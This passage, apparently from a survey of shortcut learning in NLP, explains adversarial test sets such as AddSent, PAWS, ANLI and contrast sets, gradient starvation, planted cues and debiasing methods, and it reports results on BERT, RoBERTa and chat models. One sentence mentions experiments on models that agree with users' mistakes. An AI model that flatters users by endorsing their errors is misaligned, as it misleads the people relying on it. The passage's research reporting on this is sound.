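Two years before HANS, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested for a similar shortcut in question answering. Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. A system could often find the answer by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. To see whether systems did this, they ended the paragraph with a new sentence that looked like an answer but was not one.

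Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
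4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and others throw out sentences that remain ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer.

AddSent usually has several versions of the added sentence to choose from, and it uses whichever one makes the tested model give the worst answer. The average F1 score of sixteen published models, here a measure of word overlap between their answers and the correct ones, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

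Some of that fall comes from scoring each model on its worst version of each question. In a variant called AddOneSent, Jia and Liang added one sentence picked at random, without consulting any model. The sixteen models average 46.6% on it, so about 29 of the 39 points remain without that selection. Three crowd workers also answered each question, and their majority answer scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs, 79.5% on AddSent and 89.2% on AddOneSent. Most of the human drop on AddSent occurs because anyone who answers up to five versions of a question has more chances to make a mistake.

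The errors suggest that the models rely on word matching. When the added sentence caused an error, the four models studied most closely took their answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The models were also misled less often on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, so a short question has few other words left for the added sentence to share.

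Jia and Liang also built a cruder test, AddAny, which adds ten words that need not form a sentence, searching for those that lower a particular model's score most. One version of the BiDAF model scored 4.8% on words chosen against it, and between 25% and 57% on words chosen against three other models. AddAny is therefore closer to an attack on one model, whereas the same AddOneSent sentences misled all sixteen models.

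Retraining worked no better here than for passives in HANS. Training on distractors raised a BiDAF model's score on AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when the researchers moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, hardly better than the 34.3% of a model trained without distractors. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

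### Paraphrases with scrambled words

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) noticed in *PAWS* that such pairs are rare in Quora Question Pairs, a collection of 400,000 question pairs for training models to recognise paraphrases. Only about 1,000 of its pairs have exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model can do well by assuming that questions with the same words have the same meaning.

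PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) contains 108,463 sentence pairs for testing whether a model can recognize paraphrases. To create them, the researchers used a program to swap words or names of the same kind within a sentence, then used a language model to filter out results that did not read naturally. The swaps mostly changed the sentence's meaning. To get more pairs with the same meaning, the researchers also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often changes the word order but not the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

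BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored 90.5% on Quora's own test set and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a program that always answers "yes". When BERT was also trained on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, it scored 85.0% on PAWS and still scored 90.5% on Quora.

A simple model that ignores word order gained only one point from the same extra pairs, from 29.0% to 30.0%. PAWS therefore separates two causes of failure. BERT could use word order but had not learned to, while the simpler model, like DA on HANS, could not represent it.

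The gain also partly carried over to new text. Zhang and colleagues took DIIN, one of the NLI models that did worse on hypotheses without telltale cues, and trained it on Quora questions and their scrambled versions. They then tested it on scrambled Wikipedia sentences, measuring how well it ranked paraphrases above other pairs. It scored 70.5 out of 100, compared with 46.0 without any PAWS training and 92.9 with training on Wikipedia pairs.

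### Items written to fool a model

HANS, AddSent and PAWS each test for a particular rule that models were suspected of using. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead asked people to find any failures they could. Each writer got a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to match, and immediately saw the probability a model gave to each label. If the model predicted the target label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked the items where the model's label differed from the writer's. In the second round, these made up 16.6% of items, but the checkers confirmed the writer's label for only about half of them.

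The collection, known as ANLI, has three rounds. The first targeted BERT, and the second targeted several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model whose training data included the first round. The third targeted copies trained on the second round as well. The test sets contain only confirmed failures, with 1,000 each in the first two rounds and 1,200 in the third.

One item comes from a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis, that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, follows from the story, but the model answered "neutral". The writer guessed that the word "believed" had misled it. The guess may be right, but a single item cannot confirm it. HANS, by contrast, has 1,000 items for every sentence type. A template set like HANS can test only the rules its makers thought of. Writing items against a live model can find failures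 nobody has named, but someone then has to work out what they have in common. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) did this by hand in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelling the kinds of inference in all three development sets. In a smaller analysis of 500 items per round, Nie and colleagues found that 58% needed reasoning from outside knowledge or additional facts, and that numbers and quantities were involved in 38% of first-round items.

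RoBERTa trained on all three rounds and the older NLI datasets scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds' test sets, where chance is 33%, and 92.6% on SNLI. This gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the test items. The BERT model used as the opponent in the first round scores 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only items it got wrong.

The ranking of two models can even reverse depending on which model a test set was written against. When trained on SNLI and MultiNLI alone, RoBERTa beats BERT on both of those datasets. On the first round of ANLI, written against BERT, RoBERTa scores 47.6% and BERT 0%. On the later rounds, written against RoBERTa, BERT scores higher, by 28.9% to 25.4% in the second and 28.8% to 22.1% in the third. It is therefore unclear whether such scores compare models fairly and how to interpret them. Such sets can also quickly become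 easy. Most models did poorly on SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, when it came out, but BERT soon "solved" it, according to the survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021).

Hypotheses written to fool a model still contained cues to the label. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, a RoBERTa model trained and tested without the premises scored 46.3% and 42.8%, within three points of a model given both premise and hypothesis. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the items are, but it also means that cues in the hypothesis alone could account for most of the full model's score above chance.

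### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built contrast sets without using models. Experts, usually the people who had made the original dataset, made small changes to items from its test set so that the right answer changed too. One dataset asks which of two events came first. In a sentence about an astronaut whose career followed a normal progression "once she was picked", the experts replaced "once" with "before", which reverses the order of events. Almost every word stays the same, so a cue in the unchanged words cannot give the right answer to both versions.

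Contrast sets test whether a model changes its answer when the right answer changes, while distractors in SQuAD test whether it keeps its answer when the right answer stays the same.

The researchers did this for ten datasets, none of them for NLI, and tested a strong model on each. Scores fell on every dataset, including from 93.8% to 84.2% on film reviews and from 79.9% to 54.2% on DROP, a set of questions that require counting and arithmetic. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, researchers who had not written them answered at least 100 originals and 100 edited versions from each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The largest human drop was on Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a pronoun refers to, and where the model's score fell by 15.1 points. Greater difficulty may explain part of the model's drop, but probably not all of it.

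Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency is most informative for their test of sentence structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The model they tested got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences right. If its errors on the two had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 30% of cases, but it did so in only 17.3%. When it was right about one version, it tended to be wrong about the other, as one would expect if it relied mostly on the words "demanded talks with" and little on the words that followed.

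An edit took one to three minutes on average for most of the datasets, so 1,000 examples took about a week of expert work. Gardner and colleagues note that the method, like other challenge sets, can show that a model has not learned the task properly but cannot show that it has, because nobody can write every possible variation of an item.

### Newer scores on HANS, PAWS and Adversarial NLI

The scores above come from papers published between 2017 and 2020. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave several of these tests to chat models with eight solved examples in the prompt and no special training. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open-weight model, on ANLI. The table compares both papers' results with RoBERTa's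 from 2019, in per cent.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 93 | – | 74 | 49 | 44 |
| GPT-4o, eight examples | 91 | 88 | 71 | 61 | 62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, eight examples | 90 | 87 | 74 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight examples | 87 | 73 | 69 | 62 | 60 |
| Phi-4, eight examples | 85 | 81 | 70 | 60 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned | 91 | – | 70 | 57 | 55 |

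GPT-4o's score on HANS is only three points below its score on SNLI, whereas the 2019 BERT model scored 84% on MultiNLI and 55% on HANS. Honda and Oka did not train the chat models specifically for HANS, but its pairs have been public since 2019 and may be in the models' training data. They report only overall accuracy on HANS, so GPT-4o's errors could fall mainly on conflicting pairs, as BERT's did, or on both kinds of pair, as people's did. The Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests for chat models, also uses HANS items.

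Scores on ANLI have risen less. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) reports the newest figures, for six open-weight models on ANLI's third round. Without solved examples, their F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, range from 45.5% to 61.5%. The best score with examples is 66.8%, which Gemma 3 27B reached with 24. All the models named here are small or several generations behind today's best closed models, so we cannot judge from their scores how hard ANLI still is for the best models.

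A model can score well on the dataset it was trained on and still do poorly on ANLI. Boufouss and colleagues built a version of the small Qwen model that reads lists of simple facts extracted from the two sentences instead of the sentences themselves. Trained on SNLI alone, it scored 89% on SNLI but between 28% and 33% on the three ANLI rounds, no better than guessing. With ANLI examples added to its training, it scored 58%, 48% and 45% on those rounds. The lists lose some details, such as the difference between "in 1953" and "since 1953", but the model read the same kind of lists in both cases, so the lost detail cannot fully explain its low ANLI scores after training on SNLI alone.

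GPT-4o still had difficulty with scrambled paraphrases, scoring 65% on PAWS compared with 84% on Quora pairs. Honda and Oka then changed the prompt so that the model gave reasons for every possible label before choosing one. Its PAWS score rose to 71%, but its Quora score fell to 79%. A stricter standard for what counts as the same meaning could produce both changes, so the higher PAWS score does not necessarily mean that the model used word order better.

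## Training experiments: why shortcuts are learned and what reduces them

A model trained on MultiNLI can keep word overlap as a shortcut because training lowers the model's average error, and the pairs that conflict with the shortcut hardly affect that average. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write ordinary training as a search for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

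Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels of example $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label $y_i$ falls. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.01 when the correct label has a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

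Only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, about 0.07%, conflict with the overlap rule, so a model could get all of them wrong and still label 99.93% of the training set correctly. These pairs also add little to the cross-entropy loss, even though it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model does not distinguish who did what to whom, and gives "entailment" a probability of 89% whenever the hypothesis only reuses words from the premise, which matches the proportion of supporting pairs (2,158) to conflicting ones (261). Its loss is about 0.11 on each supporting pair and 2.2 on each conflicting one, for a total of about 830, or 0.002 per pair across the whole training set. Learning to separate the two kinds of pair perfectly could lower the average loss by at most this amount. By comparison, a model that starts by guessing evenly between two answers has an average loss of 0.69.

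This explains why training does little to correct the overlap rule, but not why a model adopts it. A model that analysed the sentences would also get the supporting pairs right, and its average loss would be slightly lower. Which of the two rules a model learns therefore depends on the path training takes.

### What gradient descent learns first

Gradient descent trains a network in many small steps, each changing the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Networks trained this way tend to rely on the simplest feature that separates the classes, even when a more complex one predicts the label just as well. Shah and colleagues studied this tendency, called simplicity bias, in 2020. Word overlap is a simple feature because it only requires comparing two lists of words, while working out who paid whom also requires using word order and grammar.

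In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) describe a mechanism that could produce such a preference. Once a network has learned one feature, it correctly predicts the examples containing that feature, so those examples contribute little to the gradient. The network then gets too little signal to learn the other features in the same examples.

Two features are enough to see this. Let $x_1$ stand for word overlap and $x_2$ for sentence structure, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ for entailment and $-1$ for non-entailment. A logistic model computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and turns it into a probability of entailment, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Every entailed training pair has $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, and every other pair has $x_1=-2$ and $x_2=-1$. Both features predict the label perfectly, but overlap gives the larger signal. Each step changes the weight $w_j$ in proportion to

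$$y\,x_j\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives to the right label.

Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.5, and the push is 1 on $w_1$ and 0.5 on $w_2$, which makes $w_1$ grow twice as fast. By the time the weights reach 2 and 1, the score of an entailed pair is 5 and $p$ is 0.993. The push on $w_2$ has shrunk to 0.007, one seventy-fifth of its initial value. Without the overlap feature, a model with $w_2=1$ would give the right label a probability of only 0.73, and the push on $w_2$ would still be 0.27, 40 times as strong as with the feature.

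When a conflicting pair has full overlap ($x_1=2$) but a structure that rules out entailment ($x_2=-1$), the score is $4-1=3$, so the model wrongly gives entailment a probability of 95%. Further training on the same data does not help, because the weights stay in the ratio of two to one. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, states more generally that when the intended feature and the shortcut are both always right in training, the one with the larger magnitude determines the prediction of a linear model of this kind whenever the two disagree.

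The example is an extreme case because no training pair conflicts with the cue. A conflicting pair would produce a large gradient for as long as the model got it wrong, so even a few would affect what this two-weight model learns. But a large network can reduce its loss on a few conflicting pairs without unlearning the cue. It can memorise them, or learn a separate rule about negation that covers about half of the 261 conflicting pairs in MultiNLI.

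Pezeshki and colleagues prove their result for very wide networks, whose output is close to a linear function of their parameters, and for a task with two classes and two features. In their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They show that the stronger feature starves the weaker one whenever the two are coupled, which roughly means that they occur in the same examples.

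They also show this in a small experiment, where a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the architecture and adding standard methods against overfitting made no difference. A penalty on large output scores did help, because it keeps the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears.

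*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term before this proof was published. In one experiment, researchers altered the light intensity of cat and dog photographs so that it showed which animal was pictured. The network did not learn to use the whiskers and outlines, although they were still visible.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also be useful. If the test data share the dominant feature of the training data, a network that ignores weaker features is less likely to overfit. Standard test sets do share that feature, so the process that makes a model fail on conflicting pairs may slightly improve its benchmark score.

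### Planted shortcuts

With natural data, researchers can only infer which cue a model has learned. If they add a cue to the training data themselves, they know how often it agrees with the label and can reverse that relationship in the test set.

In 2023, Tang and colleagues added artificial patterns to the solved examples in prompts and found that language models relied on them, even with no change to the models' parameters. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, considered the patterns in such studies too simple because researchers had inserted them mechanically, without regard to the text's meaning. They planted subtler patterns in training data and fine-tuned four models on it.

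Their simplest cue was the word "honestly" in restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. They inserted it into none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. One test set followed the same pattern and another reversed it. If all five ratings are equally common, a program that answers "five stars" when the word is present and "one star" otherwise scores 40% on the first set and 0% on the second. BERT scored 63.4% and 36.4%, so it used both the cue and the content of the reviews.

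Other cues were harder to spot. One was a sentence saying where the reviewer wrote the review, which named a country for high ratings and a city for low ones. The place names differed between training and testing. Another cue was style, with a large language model rewriting texts in a formal or casual register, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The last kind was used in beer reviews, where the models had to predict the rating for palate. The researchers added a review of the aroma whose rating matched the palate rating in training but differed from it in the reversed test. The table shows how many points each model's F1 score, averaged over the labels, fell between the normal and the reversed test set. It covers Yelp, the beer reviews and a task of classifying short texts by emotion.

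| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| "Honestly" (emotions) | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Country or city (emotions) | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Formal or casual (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway (emotions) | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Rating of the aroma (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

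Scores usually dropped less for the Llama models than for BERT, but the larger and newer Llama models were not reliably better than Llama 2 7B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may also be better at noticing subtle features, including misleading ones. Some of the small drops may have occurred because the model learned less of everything from the training data, including the cue. Llama 2 7B scored only 51.4% on the normal Yelp set with "honestly", compared with 62.5% for BERT and 72.3% for Llama 2 13B.

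Weakening the cue reduced its influence. When the researchers used feature attribution on 100 Yelp reviews, they found that the word "honestly" added an average of 1.58 to BERT's score for five stars. When they cut all the insertion rates by a fifth, it added only 0.53. At the original rates, every five-star review contained the word, so its absence ruled out five stars.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, planted a shortcut in the data they used to fine-tune Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0 to 2. The test set had the opposite pattern, and the trained model did much worse on it than one trained without the correlation. The researchers also put labels such as "ambiance" and "food" into each prompt to make the cue easier to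 learn. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted the same shortcut in open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Planted cues are much cleaner than natural ones. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) selected sentences containing "the" and "and", then added the suffix "xxxx" or "yyyy" to those words. In training, the suffix matched the sentiment 90% of the time. In the ambiance set, the cue always matches whether a rating is high or low. Full word overlap, a natural cue, occurs in about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs. The experiments therefore show which kinds of cue a model can learn when the cue is strong and frequent, but not how much a model will rely on a rarer one that nobody planted.

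### Balanced data and weights

When a cue appears too often with one label, the most direct remedy is to change the training data. Researchers can discard examples that support the cue, add examples that conflict with it, or delete the cue itself. For word overlap in MultiNLI, discarding would mean keeping only 261 of the 2,158 supporting pairs, to match the 261 conflicting ones. A rule based on overlap would then be right only half the time, but a model would have just 522 high-overlap pairs to learn from.

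Adding examples avoids this loss, and language models can now write them. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) compared the three methods on a fine-tuned Llama 2 and found that adding generated examples best combined lower bias with good task performance. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) used restaurant reviews in which a mention of food correlated with the overall rating. A language model rewrote each review as it might have read if its mention of food were different, and training on the rewritten reviews beat all the other methods tested. Added examples can also create a new cue. For example, BERT learned from extra HANS pairs to reject passives.

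Reweighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the loss of some examples. If each of the 261 conflicting pairs counts 8.3 times, together they count as much as the 2,158 supporting ones. This requires someone to know the shortcut. Just Train Twice doesn't, because it trains one model normally and then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, this raised BERT's scores on the three conflicting parts of HANS to 34%, 26% and 34%, but lowered its SNLI score by almost five points. It also lowered RoBERTa's overall HANS score by two points. The examples that a good model gets wrong include mislabelled and unusually hard ones, and the second model learns little about the shortcut from giving those more weight.

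The weights can also come from a model that sees only part of the input. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and weighted each example by

$$w=\frac{1}{c^{1.5}+\epsilon},$$

where $c$ is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. An example with $c=0.9$ gets a weight of about 1.2 and one with $c=0.4$ about 4. The main model's answers then agreed with the hypothesis-only model's 45.0% of the time instead of 49.9%, and its accuracy barely changed (89.1% instead of 89.3%). This is weak evidence, since the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The formula also has a flaw. It lowers the weight of every example on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, including those on which it is confidently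 wrong, and these are the conflicting examples that training most needs.

### Product of experts

Despite its title, Mathew's paper uses plain reweighting. In an actual product of experts, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer used against dataset biases in 2019, two models answer together during training. One is a bias-only model, which can see nothing but the shortcut. The other is the main model, which sees everything. Their joint probability for a label is the product of their separate ones, rescaled so that the probabilities of all labels add up to 1:

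$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,b(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,b(y'\mid x)}.$$

Here $p$ is the main model's probability and $b$ is the bias-only model's. Training lowers the loss of the joint prediction but updates only the main model's parameters. The researchers remove the bias-only model before testing.

For a pair with full word overlap, the bias-only model might give entailment 0.9 and non-entailment 0.1, while the main model still gives each 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. If the right answer is entailment, the joint prediction is already good, and training pushes the main model's score with a strength of only $1-0.9=0.1$. If the right answer is non-entailment, the strength is 0.9. In ordinary training, it would be 0.5 in both cases. A pair that conflicts with the shortcut therefore pushes the main model nine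 times as hard as one that supports it.

Suppose that after training, the main model assigns a probability of 0.3 to entailment and 0.7 to non-entailment for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor". Used alone, it gives the correct answer, non-entailment. If the bias-only model were still attached, its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would make the products 0.27 and 0.07, and the joint answer would be entailment, with a probability of 79%. The bias-only model already supplied the overlap rule during training, so training did not push the main model to learn it.

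### HANS scores after retraining

A bias-only model needs a list of shortcuts, and Ravuru and Srivastava had language models draw one up for MultiNLI. GPT-4o looked at batches of training pairs without their labels and proposed surface patterns, such as more than half the words overlapping. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. Ten patterns passed statistical tests for occurring with a label more often than expected, including three versions of word overlap and several kinds of negation. GPT-4o may have known some of these from published work on MultiNLI, so the list is only weak evidence that the method can find shortcuts nobody has described.

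To find out which patterns a model relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite premise-hypothesis pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. They counted a pattern as used if the model's probability for the label associated with it then dropped. By this measure, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The pattern most strongly linked to its label was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither model appeared to use it, though this test had only 27 rewritten pairs. The same procedure found no shortcuts on film reviews. Words such as "excellent" strongly predicted a favourable review, but BERT's answer hardly changed when GPT-4o expressed the same opinion without them.

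They then retrained both models with a product of experts whose bias-only model was given only the list of patterns. The table gives percentage accuracy on the conflicting pairs for each of the three HANS rules and on all of HANS, with the standard deviation over three runs. "With weights" means they also reweighted examples to balance each pattern across the labels.

| Model and training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
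|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| BERT, with weights | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 5.1 | 52.0 ± 4.4 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |
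| RoBERTa, with weights | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |

BERT improved on every part, and both versions of the method kept its MultiNLI accuracy within 1.2 points of ordinary training. But it still labelled most of the conflicting subsequence and constituent pairs as entailment. The overlap score varied so much between runs differing only in random seed that a single run could have shown either a modest gain or a dramatic one.

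Replacing BERT with RoBERTa helped more than any of these remedies. After ordinary training on the same MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa correctly classified 80.5% of the conflicting overlap pairs. The two models have similar architectures, but RoBERTa was pretrained on a larger amount of general text. Whether a model learns the overlap rule therefore depends on both MultiNLI and how well the model can already use grammar when it first sees the task. Better grammatical ability would make the intended feature stronger relative to overlap.

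Models that improved on HANS could still do poorly on other benchmarks. RoBERTa trained with a product of experts scored between 27% and 32% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, below the 33% expected from guessing.

### Removing a shortcut inside the network

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried to delete shortcuts from a model that had already learned them, using a method called LEACE. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If a linear classifier can detect a feature such as word overlap, that feature corresponds to certain directions in the space. LEACE computes these directions and removes the differences between inputs along them, so that no linear classifier can recover the feature.

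In BERT, this raised the scores on conflicting pairs to 50%, 36% and 34%. The score for overlap was about as high as with a product of experts, and the score for subsequences was higher. But BERT's accuracy on the supporting pairs fell to 72%, so part of the gain on conflicting pairs must come from answering "no" more often. BERT also lost about 15 points on MultiNLI, and RoBERTa's overall HANS score fell from 74.5% to 71.6%. The directions that carry the shortcut seem to also carry information the models need for the task. This is plausible for word overlap, since a hypothesis that follows from a premise usually shares words with it.

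This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about where a shortcut is located. The experiment shows that the feature is present in the representation and that removing it changes the answers, but it does not isolate a component that computes only the overlap rule.

### When only some shortcuts are known

A list of shortcuts is seldom complete. In image classifiers, researchers had already found that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase errors due to another, which they called the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi works out when this happens in a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength $s$, and a correct answer requires

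$$s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{supporting}}s_j-\sum_{\text{conflicting}}s_j>0,$$

where "core" is the intended feature. The first sum runs over the shortcuts that point to the right answer on the example in question, and the second over those that point to the wrong one. Training on edited examples, in which a shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, removes that shortcut from both sums.

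The strength of an imperfect feature is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 2 (right 88% of the time), word overlap 3 (95%) and negation 1.5 (82%). The table gives the total for each kind of example, and a negative total means a wrong answer.

| Shortcuts that mislead | Neither removed | Negation removed | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
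| Overlap only | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Negation only | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Both | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Removing negation makes the model fail on examples where only overlap misleads, because negation supported the right answer there and without it the core is too weak to outweigh overlap. Accuracy on a challenge set for word overlap would drop, even though the model relies on one fewer shortcut. The total for the worst kind of example still rises, from −2.5 to −1.0, and Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group. The last column shows that removing only the strongest shortcut can be enough, as long as the core outweighs the rest.

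Alavi tested this mainly on images, including photographs of birds with two planted shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Making the model ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs with a misleading watermark. Its accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when training covered both shortcuts. The theory was less accurate in a test with deep networks and four shortcuts. It predicted no change for groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been removed, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, mostly because other shortcuts had led the model to the right answer when the core feature was wrong.

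The only language experiment trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Adding twelve kinds of rewritten sentence pairs to the training data raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Several procedures for selecting the most useful rewrites did no better, scoring between 62.3% and 62.8%. When nobody knows which shortcuts matter, using every available kind of rewrite may therefore be better than choosing among them.

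An edit meant to change only the shortcut may also change the right answer. In the bird experiment, Alavi targeted the background but not the watermark, and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the other class while keeping the old label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Such edits teach the model that the bird is an unreliable guide to the label, which leaves the watermark as the better one. Error rates of this size are realistic for text. When a person checked 50 of Ravuru and Srivastava's rewritten NLI pairs, five no longer clearly had the right label, even though a second language model had approved them all. The researchers used their pairs only to test for shortcuts, not for training.

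### Remedies in larger models

Most remedies have been tested on BERT-sized models fine-tuned for one task. The gains may not carry over to chat models, which have learned far more before fine-tuning and whose shortcuts nobody has listed. Zhou and colleagues also found that how well a remedy works can depend on the type of shortcut. One method, A2R, bases its answer on whole sentences that it selects as evidence. It was almost unaffected when the cue was a sentence naming a country or city, presumably because it could leave that sentence out. But its F1 score on Yelp fell by 32 points, more than BERT's, when the cue was a formal or casual style, which runs through every sentence.

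Researchers have also used the ambiance shortcut in tests on larger models. Wichers and colleagues tried a remedy that resembles a product of experts, with an instruction in place of the bias-only model. Each training prompt included an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance. Because the training answers fitted this instruction, training put less pressure on the model to learn the habit as a general rule. The researchers left the instruction out at test time. The best of six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, even though every training example supported the shortcut.

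Instructions about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the remedy also requires someone to have identified the shortcut. Its effect can also depend on wording. In another experiment by Wichers and colleagues, on models that agree with users' mistakes, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

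Africa and Mani tested methods that do not require knowing what the shortcut is. They had models that had learned the ambiance rule generate new training answers, then selected or revised these answers for consistency, for example by keeping an answer only if the model gave it in several formats. Across 173 runs with five such methods, reliance on the shortcut fell in half the runs and rose in the other half, and the average change was less than four points. A model that consistently follows a shortcut gives consistent answers, so checking for consistency cannot distinguish shortcut answers from correct ones. Two further methods trained models to respond the same way to prompts with and without a misleading cue. One lowered reliance on the ambiance rule by 13 points on average and the other raised it by 10, but results varied so much between runs that neither change was statistically significant.

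## Chat models on the Shortcut Suite

The remedies that researchers tried on BERT and Llama change how a model is trained, which people who use a chat model through a prompt can't do. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models on NLI questions from the Shortcut Suite, their collection of test sets, without training the models on the task.

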